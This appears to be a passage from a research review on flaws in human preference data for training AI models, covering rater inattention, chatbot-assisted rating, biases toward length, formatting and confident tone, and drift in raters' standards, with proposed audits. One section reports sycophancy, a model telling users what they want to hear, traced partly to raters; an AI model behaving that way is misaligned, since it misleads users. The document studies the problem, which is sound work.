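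These were sentiment labels from three people, and no comparable study of runs in preference data seems to exist. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters while they work distort their choices, and proposes an audit. The closest measurements are of inconsistency. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* excluded the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average scores moved by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing any group of raters would change some close verdicts, but the inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so more labels of the same kind would not average it out. Raters can score inconsistently because they skip the reading, have no real opinion, or interpret the question differently each time.

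For pairwise choices, the simplest check is how often the rater picks each side. If software places the two answers at random, a rater who reads them should choose the left about half the time. If a rater picks the left automatically in a share s of comparisons and judges the rest properly, they will choose the left in about 0.5 + s/2 of all comparisons. A rater who chooses the left 60 per cent of the time may therefore be skipping the reading in a fifth of comparisons. Over 400 comparisons, chance seldom moves a careful rater's share by more than five points from half. Long runs on one side are weaker evidence, because a careful rater can expect about one run of ten or more in 1,000 comparisons.

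Attention checks can miss this kind of decline. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked at people who had labelled small photographs of animals and vehicles. Nine had passed the dataset's checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of a session to the second. More than 2,500 people worked on that dataset, so such large falls were rare, and some may be due to chance. If tiredness was the cause, shorter sessions should help.

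### Handing the choice to a chatbot

A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice has made no judgement of their own. In Krosnick's terms, this is strong satisficing. It is harder to notice than random clicking because the chatbot's choices will be consistent and usually sensible, and may also pass attention checks.

Estimates of how often crowdworkers use chatbots come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. They relied on keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text. The temptation to use a chatbot was unusually strong because it could save workers almost all the labour of summarising.

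A later study on Prolific, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found much less chatbot use. It analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than the answer required, and the researchers then checked each case by hand. About 9 per cent had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, even though the studies included measures to deter this. The method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and some of the pasted text might have come from somewhere other than a chatbot.

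The two figures do not establish a decline, because the platform, the task and the method all changed. They are, however, evidence against assuming that a third or more of online workers use a chatbot for everything. A survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that a higher share, 34 per cent of participants, had used AI tools to help with open-ended survey answers. "Help" may mean anything from correcting grammar to writing the whole answer, so the share who had AI write whole answers could be lower.

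In the keystroke study, the flagged participants outperformed the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. A developer who ranks candidates by the quality of their written work could therefore hire the chatbot users first. The flagged participants were also less consistent on questionnaire scales, where they would have had to click the answers themselves, and more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. Several weak signs together may be more useful than any one of them.

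None of these studies measured chatbot use when workers choose between two AI answers, and there seems to be no public estimate of it. Workers could use chatbots less often for this task than for writing, because clicking is easier than copying two long texts into another window, or more often, because a click leaves no text to examine. Long answers and pay per comparison increase the benefit of using a chatbot for the same reason they increase the benefit of skimming.

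If a rater let a chatbot choose, a project meant to find out what people like would pay for human labour but record what an unknown chatbot likes. The chatbot's answers may also depend on how the form is designed. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave Kern's 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 task designs and found that the labels depended on the design. The designs varied the order of the questions, the number of tweets shown at once and whether the model had to state its confidence.

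Keystroke records do little to reveal a choice copied from a chatbot, but a rating page can record when someone copies an answer's text or leaves the window for a long time. An honest rater may do both to check a fact, so either is a reason to ask the rater about it rather than dismiss them. The developer can also run the same pairs through popular chatbots and look for raters who agree with one of them far more often than other raters do. This works best on pairs where the choice is a matter of taste, since careful people and good chatbots will both reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. Asking for a short spoken reason on a few random comparisons would make copying more awkward, but it would also lengthen the task and should raise the pay.

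## Shortcuts based on how an answer looks

Length, layout, tone and agreement with what the user seems to believe can sway even a rater who reads both answers in full. These cues are easy to notice and often go with quality, but they are not what the rater is supposed to judge. For example, a long answer about sleep may cover more causes of sleeplessness, or it may repeat itself. A rater who picks it for its length without checking which is using a shortcut.

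There is good evidence that raters' choices follow such cues, but it does not show that raters learned to use them by doing many tasks, since a beginner may use them from the first comparison.

### Length

An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that people preferred the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time in 19,600 comparisons from the WebGPT project. This preference was mild, and it may have been sensible if the longer answers were better on average. But the scores of the reward model trained on these choices tracked length much more closely.

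A later experiment deliberately changed the length of answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers to be excellent, good or intermediate in quality. The better answer was also longer in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons. To separate quality from length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them 300 pairs they had already judged, with the weaker answer regenerated to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version of the weaker one had about 1,400.

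The lawyers had originally picked the excellent answer in 70.3 per cent of these pairs. With the lengths reversed, they picked it in 43.7 per cent. If the reversal only turned length from an advantage into an equal disadvantage, length was worth half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. With equal lengths, the lawyers would then have picked the excellent answer 57 per cent of the time, so its other qualities were worth 7 points above chance.

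That assumption is doubtful, because some of the 800 words Claude added may have been useful. The lawyers had also seen the excellent answer before, so it may have impressed them less the second time. Even so, a drop this large suggests that subject expertise doesn't protect raters from favouring longer answers. In the original comparisons, the size of the gap in length made little difference. The lawyers chose the better answer 64 per cent of the time when the two were within 337 words of each other, and 66 per cent of the time when they were more than 960 words apart. A rule like "take the longer one" would produce this pattern, since it ignores how much longer the answer is.

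People also favour longer answers when the answers are spoken. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that converse in speech, human judges had a length bias of 12.9 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for AI judges.

### Lists, headings and bold type

Long answers usually contain more formatting, so a study of one has to control for the other. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) did this with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers added the differences in formatting to a Bradley–Terry model that already had a score for each of 116 AI models, so the estimates do not simply reflect good models using more bold type.

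When bold type was considered alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27 per cent higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19 per cent when the researchers included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11 per cent when they added length and several measures of language. An 11 per cent increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6 per cent. Length itself added 8.3 per cent to the odds. The figure for lists fell from 16.8 per cent when considered alone to 1.7 per cent with everything included, and chance could explain the smaller figure. Most of the apparent preference for lists reflected features that tend to accompany them.

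Varied vocabulary had the strongest positive association in the full analysis, at 16.8 per cent. Voters have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so these voters evidently looked at more than the layout.

The effects on each vote were small, but the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models up or down by at least ten places. The adjusted rankings did not match models' abilities on outside tests more clearly than the original ones, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions. Subtracting the effect of formatting would be a mistake if people like formatting because it makes an answer easier to use.

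The researchers in the French study decided in advance which features to count, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find them. They turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such data into a few recognisable parts, represented each pair using about four features out of 32. A language model named the features from examples. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

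They applied the method to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics. On LMArena, a public voting site similar to Compar:IA, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, where people chose among four answers that a model had written to express diverse values, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. This isn't directly comparable with the much smaller French figure for lists, which measures the effect of a typical difference in the number of list items, not of choosing paragraphs over bullet points.

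Raters disagreed more about the choice between lists and paragraphs than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of the Community Alignment raters preferred paragraphs, while the rest strongly preferred lists. The preference also varied with age, education and gender, so a change in the mix of raters can be mistaken for a change in taste.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers on Prolific then checked each answer for various kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

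| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards, reporting the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so the true rates are uncertain, and the cautious answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and asserted less. Complicated language was a better guide to accuracy than confidence was. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6 per cent of answers written in technical language and 25 per cent of those in simple words.

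Hosking and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. An earlier experiment with raters recruited the same way suggests that they were paying attention. When the researchers slipped in answers to the wrong question, raters scored these below the proper answer more than 97 per cent of the time. Raters can tell that an answer is off topic just by reading it, but they can't tell that a confidently stated date is false without checking it. Wen and colleagues (2024) also studied wrong answers that persuade raters who have limited time.

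More recent data suggest that people's taste for confidence depends on the subject. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, most of which came from Mechanical Turk workers, Movva and colleagues found that answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse. On Reddit, where the data consist of users' votes on one another's comments, definitive answers without qualifications did 8 points better. In PRISM, whose raters often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral did 8 points worse, and answers that refused to give any opinion did 14 points worse. The Anthropic result doesn't separate honest doubt from evasion, and a rater may reasonably want more honest doubt and less evasion.

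### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference data and traced part of this tendency to the raters, who were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In its review of evidence on such biases, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that this match was among the features that best predicted the raters' choices.

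In many datasets, raters write their own prompts and then choose between the replies. If they prefer replies that agree with them, they may like hearing their own views, or they may think a good assistant should agree with its user. A developer could test this by having raters judge conversations that other people wrote. Raters who still prefer the agreeable reply when they reject the user's opinion probably think that agreeing is good service. The distinction matters for crowdworkers who judge other people's prompts all day, because they have no personal stake in most of the opinions they read.

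Movva and colleagues did not measure agreement with the user directly, but some of their features come close. Answers in Community Alignment that framed things optimistically and left out criticism gained 12 points, while Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and negative consequences. A developer who combines the two datasets will train on opposite preferences, even if neither group has changed its mind.

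### Using a cue and learning it through practice

To separate these two claims, it helps to add a rater's experience to the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the difference in length between answers A and B, measured in standard deviations, and let q be everything else that makes the rater favour A. Let n be 1 for the rater's first comparison, 2 for the second, and so on. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + (b + c × log₂ n) × d)))

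The number b is how much the rater relies on length at the start, and c is how much this reliance grows each time the rater's experience doubles. Suppose q is 0, d is 1, b is 0.08 and c is 0.02. The rater picks the longer answer 52 per cent of the time at first and 57 per cent of the time by the 1,024th comparison. A beginner with b at 0.28 would also pick it 57 per cent of the time, so researchers can't distinguish the beginner from the experienced rater if the dataset doesn't record n.

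The studies of cues described above measure this reliance but do not relate it to experience, so they support the first claim but do not test the second. Zilinskas and colleagues could not account for people who voted repeatedly. Movva and colleagues compared raters by age, country, education, gender and politics. Lambert's textbook still lists the effect of repetitive labelling as an open question. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, one obstacle is that the datasets available to researchers seldom record what a rater has seen before or how long the rater has been working.

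The limited evidence suggests that people need little practice to use these cues. Visitors to public voting sites also reward formatting, though some of them may vote often. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into decisions to argue that people asked about something unfamiliar often have no preference ready and build one from whatever stands out. In one case from their data, a rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, although only the wording differed. Length and bold type stand out at first sight, so even a beginner may rely on them.

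Practice could still make raters rely more on a cue such as length. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had just compared answers where the longer one was almost always more thorough. Anyone who noticed this might have started using length as a guide, and would then have been misled when the researchers reversed the pattern. Raters could also come to rely less on such cues if they learn how often long answers are padded or grow tired of bullet points.

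On Compar:IA, the association between votes and bold type was much weaker among people who voted after several turns of conversation than among those who voted after one. The association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people rely less on layout as they get to know the two models. But voters chose whether to continue, and having a long conversation is different from having long experience of rating.

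Some existing data could support a proper test. Community Alignment identifies its raters, and some of them made at least 200 judgements. Hosking and colleagues let people take part up to 200 times. A researcher could compare each person's early choices with their later ones if the records can be put in order. The pairs of answers would also have to be similar throughout, because if a developer's models write longer and better answers as a contract goes on, raters will choose the longer answer more often without having formed any habit.

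A developer can avoid that problem by giving new and practised raters the same pairs. If one group chose the longer answer 56 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, each group would need to make about 2,400 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the number needed in practice would be higher. Recording the time per comparison would show whether any greater reliance on length went with faster choices.

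### Other reasons veterans might favour a cue

If veterans turned out to choose longer answers than newcomers, the cause might be practice, but it might also be their instructions. Hosking and colleagues showed how easily instructions can influence ratings by comparing two groups who scored the overall quality of the same answers. One group first checked each answer for a list of possible errors, and its scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of the group that had no list. Similarly, a form that asks whether an answer is complete and well organised will probably lead raters to choose long answers with headings. Those raters would be following their instructions, so a developer who dislikes the result should rewrite the form.

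People may also like the feature itself. One rater in Community Alignment explained that a list made a planned route easier to read and understand, which is a good reason to prefer it. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 such explanations with the features their program had found, and 60 per cent mentioned at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen features. These raters were often aware of what had influenced them, although people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

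Answers in Community Alignment that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the raters were objecting to irrelevance. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model could learn from such choices to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

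Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out. Suppose 100 people apply to be raters and 18 of them prefer paragraphs to lists, as in Community Alignment. The developer's staff like lists, and their test of whether applicants agree with them rejects half of those 18 and nobody else. Only 9 of the remaining 91 raters, or about 10 per cent, prefer paragraphs. The share falls further if raters who prefer paragraphs find the guidelines annoying and leave sooner. Six months later, the work will seem to have given the veterans a taste for lists, even though the developer picked people who already had it.

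A developer can test several of these explanations on the same pairs. Giving a random half of the raters instructions that don't mention organisation shows how much of the preference comes from the instructions. Showing raters the same words as paragraphs and as a list shows whether they like the layout itself, because the content is identical. The developer can also measure selection by keeping the choices of applicants who failed the test and of raters who later quit.

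### Reused templates

Practice may also affect what raters write. In projects where raters compose their own prompts, a person who finds an opening that works can reuse it with a word or two changed. The incentive to do this is strongest for people who do a lot of the work, such as the 50 or so people in Ganguli and colleagues' red-team project who averaged more than 600 conversations each. If a worker bases 600 conversations on ten templates, the conversations contain far fewer than 600 ideas, and the worker has compared answers to nearly the same request dozens of times.

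Anyone can look for this in the published red-team data, because each record identifies the worker. Software can group opening messages that are the same apart from a few words. Comparisons between workers have to use equal numbers of conversations, because someone with 600 has about 180,000 pairs of openings in which to find a near repeat, while someone with 30 has only 435. Drawing 30 conversations at random from each prolific worker makes the comparison fairer.

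A high rate of template reuse among prolific workers would not prove that practice caused it, since people who like templates can work faster and so become prolific. A rise in reuse between the same worker's first 30 conversations and last 30 would be better evidence. A project's rules can also affect reuse, since a developer may discourage repetition, as Bai and colleagues did.

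## Checking whether raters' judgements are stable over time

Checking whether raters change requires showing them the same material at different times. Developers seldom do this on purpose, because having an old pair judged again costs as much as having a new one judged. The largest body of evidence comes from a public website that happened to keep old models in its comparisons for months.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

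Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) ask two anonymous models a question, then vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgement, unlike a vote for one answer, which is relative. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the site's public records to test whether votes on the same models changed over time. They kept only models with fixed versions, which were either dated vendor releases or models with publicly downloadable weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

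For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes made up 17.1 per cent of the votes over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

The site's overall figures did not show this change because the models' answers improved as voters became harsher, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across all votes, the share was 19.4 per cent in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last. Counting a tie as half a win, a model from the last month would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from the first.

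Choices between the two answers were steadier. Chen and colleagues calculated how often the stronger model of a pair won when voters picked a winner. Over more than seven months of 2024, this share probably changed by less than 2 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. One would expect this from a rater who grows stricter with every answer but still ranks answers in the same order.

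In the earlier months, the stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level before settling 4 to 6 points below it from December. Few people voted in those months, and they saw a small set of early models, so the fall may be peculiar to that period, but it rules out the claim that choices were stable throughout.

Voters' tastes can change even when the stronger model's share of votes stays the same. If voters came to dislike bullet points, the stronger model would lose votes in some pairs and gain them in others. The 2024 result is good evidence that voters could still recognise the better model, but it provides little evidence about whether their preferences for length or layout changed.

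Chen and colleagues also checked whether something other than the voters caused the rise. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty and the conversation's length reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.57 points. On easy English questions it was 1.30. Vendors can change a model's hidden instructions or length limit without changing its version, so the researchers also checked pairs whose answers had stayed about the same length, where the rise was 1.16. Within the periods between changes to the website, it was between 1.03 and 2.61, depending on how many changes they counted. None of these checks removed the rise, but several made it smaller, so 1.71 may overstate how much people changed.

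### How much of the change comes from practice

Changes in who was voting can't explain the whole rise in "both are bad" votes, because the same voters also chose that option more often over time. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Among the 1,292 who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, with a wider margin of error.

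In the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times on the site were also 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer earlier votes. But this compares different people, so part of the gap may reflect differences between those who kept voting and those who didn't. Within the same voter, the rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, or 1.50 after adjusting for the number of earlier votes, so perhaps a fifth of the rise was linked to voting experience. This estimate is rough because a person's votes accumulate as the months pass.

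Newcomers were also harsher the later they joined. With each month, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. The difference between newcomers in May 2023 and those in August 2024 was 11.6 points. These people had no practice on the site, so practice there explains only part of the change. Many had presumably used chatbots elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each answer against the AI they are used to. That standard would have to change slowly, because seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next.

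A developer therefore can't restore last year's standard by replacing experienced raters with new ones. The newcomers will have used this year's chatbots.

The study is limited as evidence about paid raters because its voters were volunteers who liked comparing chatbots, and ten votes is very little practice compared with a six-week contract. The site identified voters by network address, so two people in one household could count as a single voter who had changed. It had no record of which other AI systems people used, so Chen and colleagues could not test their explanation directly. A "both are bad" vote could also mean either that a person demands more or that they read more closely and notice more faults.

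### Different scores for similar prompts

The Arena records contain no prompts or answers, so they can't show whether a person would judge the same text the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, whose raters scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and in 136 of these (19.9 per cent) the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Yet they report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs.

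Both figures can be right, because some raters supply many more pairs than others. Suppose one rater has 80 pairs, 8 of them inconsistent, and two others each have 10 pairs, 6 of them inconsistent. Together they have 20 inconsistent pairs out of 100, but the median rater's rate is 60 per cent.

More probably, the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In a later check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4 per cent. They also mention that an earlier draft gave 26.55 per cent as the share of PRISM raters with at least one inconsistent pair. If that figure refers to the set of 683, most raters in that set had no inconsistent pairs, so the median would be zero.

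Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and a person may reasonably give different scores to different answers. The larger set may also compare scores for different answers, because PRISM raters usually scored several models' answers to one opening prompt.

To find true repeats, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers had only included pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases are examples of inconsistency and can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

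Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion to report. Most of these involved greetings, thanks or simple facts. In 14 cases the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. The sorting depended on whether the researchers could imagine a preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to end up in the first group.

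Their result on harm ratings uses a different measure. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared how much each person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among random sets of prompts that the person had scored. The more variable half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's. The 18.6 per cent of changed verdicts comes from simulated five-rater panels that decided by majority.

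Using only the steadier half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11 per cent, and using only the more variable half changed it on 11 prompts. Both counts are lower than the headline figure, which seems to be their sum.

The result does not establish that the variable raters were unreliable, because high variability within a theme does not necessarily mean poor judgement. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one varies more than a rater who gives both 90, but may be paying closer attention.

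Inattention is the simplest explanation for inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against it because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently, and because they depended on the wording and the subject. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Five per cent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to the two versions of a harmless question about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24 per cent for a request to override a reactor's safety systems. Random clicking would have affected both pairs about equally. Skimming might have affected them differently, since technical prompts are harder to skim, and people who pass an attention check can still lose interest in later prompts.

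Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. The researchers did not test rating experience.

### The same choice, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested more directly whether people repeat their pairwise choices, though with few people. Participants from Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68 per cent). The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly better".

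We would expect 68 per cent agreement if people had fixed preferences but picked the wrong answer one time in five, because two choices would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This model slightly overstates the participants' error rate, because they could also answer "about the same" on the second occasion, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change.

With 75 choices, the margin of error on the 68 per cent is at least 11 points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Three days is also too short for raters to gain much practice. The study gives a first estimate of the ordinary noise in such choices, which a developer needs before interpreting a change over six weeks.

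Raters are more consistent on some questions. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they later re-rated a pair with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This standard is loose, since two random ratings would meet it 52 per cent of the time, but meeting it every time is still impressive. Judging similarity probably depends less on taste than judging which answer is better.

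Group results can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measured people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that random halves of its data gave almost the same results, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. But random halves can't reveal drift, because each contains both early and late choices. To look for drift, a developer can split the data by date.

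Long practice at one narrow judgement can make a rater more sensitive. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items were repeated later without warning. One annotator gave repeated items the same label 76 per cent of the time and the other 84 per cent, and few items moved into or out of the "annoying" group. Yet the first annotator reported becoming more alert to some uses, and marked 11.5 per cent of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the main set and 17.9 per cent in a set labelled later.

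The hidden repeats could not have revealed that rise, because each one appeared in the same batch as the original. The later set also contained different sentences, which may explain part of the rise. Including a few of the same sentences in both sets would have helped show whether the different sentences contributed.

### Repeats and anchor items

A developer needs repeats, which are items the same rater judges twice, to measure how noisy that rater's judgements are. The developer also needs anchor items, a fixed set that raters judge in every period, to measure whether the whole pool's judgements have shifted.

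Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and, if possible, a new session. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random, but too few to rank the other raters. A rater whose long-run agreement is 80 per cent could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent on 20 repeats.

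Twenty items in between may not be enough to make a rater forget a memorable pair, so waiting several days before repeating it is safer. Two gaps are useful, one of about three days and one from the first week of the contract to the last. If raters agree with their earlier judgements clearly less often over the long gap, something besides ordinary noise is contributing.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose raters judge the same 100 pairs in weeks one and six, and switch sides on 20. If 10 switches are towards the longer answer and 10 towards the shorter, the raters are noisy but show no drift. If 17 are towards the longer answer and 3 towards the shorter, their taste has probably changed, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 400 times.

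In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 annotators each label 30 dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. The time per dialogue fell from 6.56 minutes to 5.86. Psychologists and communication experts listed 3.27 possible consequences of giving in to the influence on the second round, up from 2.28, while teachers, parents and teenagers stayed at about 2.5. The average number of influence techniques that annotators found hardly changed, but only because the experts found more and the others found fewer. A developer should check each group of raters separately before concluding that nothing has changed.

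Practice may have caused these changes, but so may the question session after the first round, or the fact that the annotators had seen those 30 dialogues before. Rotating the anchor items avoids this repetition. A developer with a six-week contract could divide 120 anchor pairs into six sets of 20 and give each rater one set a week, in an order randomised for each rater. Every set would then appear every week, but no rater would see the same anchor twice.

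If 50 raters each make 400 comparisons a week and 5 per cent of these are anchors, they will produce 1,000 anchor judgements a week. Comparing the first two weeks with the last two would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 4.4 percentage points from an initial 50/50 split. This assumes that the judgements are independent, so in practice the shift would have to be somewhat larger to have the same chance of being detected.

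The best anchors for detecting drift are pairs on which raters are divided. A change in taste that moves a 50:50 split to 60:40 would move a 95:5 split only to about 97:3. Some anchors should present the same content as a list and as paragraphs, or at two lengths, so that a shift can be traced to format or length. A few should contain a serious factual error, to show whether raters have become careless. Greetings make poor anchors because they give raters little to judge.

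Chen and colleagues recommend using fixed pairs of prompts and answers, a stricter standard than keeping only the models fixed, because the prompts would still change. They also suggest asking raters which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable, to record relative and absolute judgements separately. Reviewers should not comment on the fixed pairs, because doing so will teach raters the expected choice.

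To check whether raters have become stricter through practice or because standards have risen generally, the developer can recruit a few new raters in the last week and give them the same anchors. If the new raters are as strict as the experienced ones, standards have probably risen among chatbot users, as on Chatbot Arena. If the new raters are more lenient, practice is the likelier cause. The comparison with the first week should include only raters who stayed to the end.

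### Telling drift from other changes

Anchor items show that something has changed, but a developer needs good records to find out why. Most of the details in the table are easy to save during the work, and many are impossible to recover later.

| What to log | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| A rater identifier that stays the same throughout | Raters who changed from a change of raters |
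| When the pair appeared and when the rater chose | Faster work from slower work; long breaks from steady work |
| Position in the session, and the previous pair | Tiredness and order effects from lasting habits |
| Which answer was on the left | Preference for an answer from a habit of clicking one side |
| Number of earlier comparisons, here and elsewhere | Practice from the passing of time |
| Version of the instructions and form, and any feedback | Obedience to new rules from a change in taste |
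| Source of the prompt and versions of the models | A change in the rater from a change in the material |

A change of raters can look like drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling. The new annotator marked 66.7 per cent of items as showing stigma, while the other two marked 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. If all three labelled equally many items, the average was about 40 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the two experienced annotators. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the team had become more sensitive or that the material contained more stigma.

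Time can also be confounded with other factors. Agreement among the students who labelled tweets in Setswana fell from batch to batch, and runs of identical labels grew longer. But Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that the average time between the students' labels for the same tweet was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, which they could not have learned from batch numbers alone.

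The most awkward alternative explanation is that the prompts have become harder, because people ask chatbots for more as the chatbots improve. Anchors avoid this problem because their prompts never change. A developer without anchors can set aside a random tenth of the first week's pairs before anyone judges them and mix them into the last week's work. Random selection makes these pairs about as hard as the ones raters judged in the first week, so a difference in verdicts probably comes from the raters. This adds almost no work, because each pair still needs only one judgement.

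If the data already exist, the only option may be to adjust for the difficulty of the prompts, as Chen and colleagues did. It helped that a single language model had tagged every prompt by the same written criteria, so "complex" meant the same thing in 2023 and 2024. But the tags and other recorded features explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in votes on the same pair of models, and unrecorded differences in difficulty could matter more. When the researchers looked only at prompts that many people had sent, the rise was 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so there may have been no change.

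### Estimating and subtracting a month effect

Once raters have judged the anchors in two periods, a developer can estimate how much their standard has shifted and correct other results for it. Suppose 400 raters judge each pair each month, saying whether both answers are unacceptable. Pair T includes an answer from the developer's own model, which has not changed.

| Pair | Rejected in month 1 | Rejected in month 3 | Change in points |
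|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor P | 10% | 14% | +4 |
| Anchor Q | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Anchor R | 30% | 36% | +6 |
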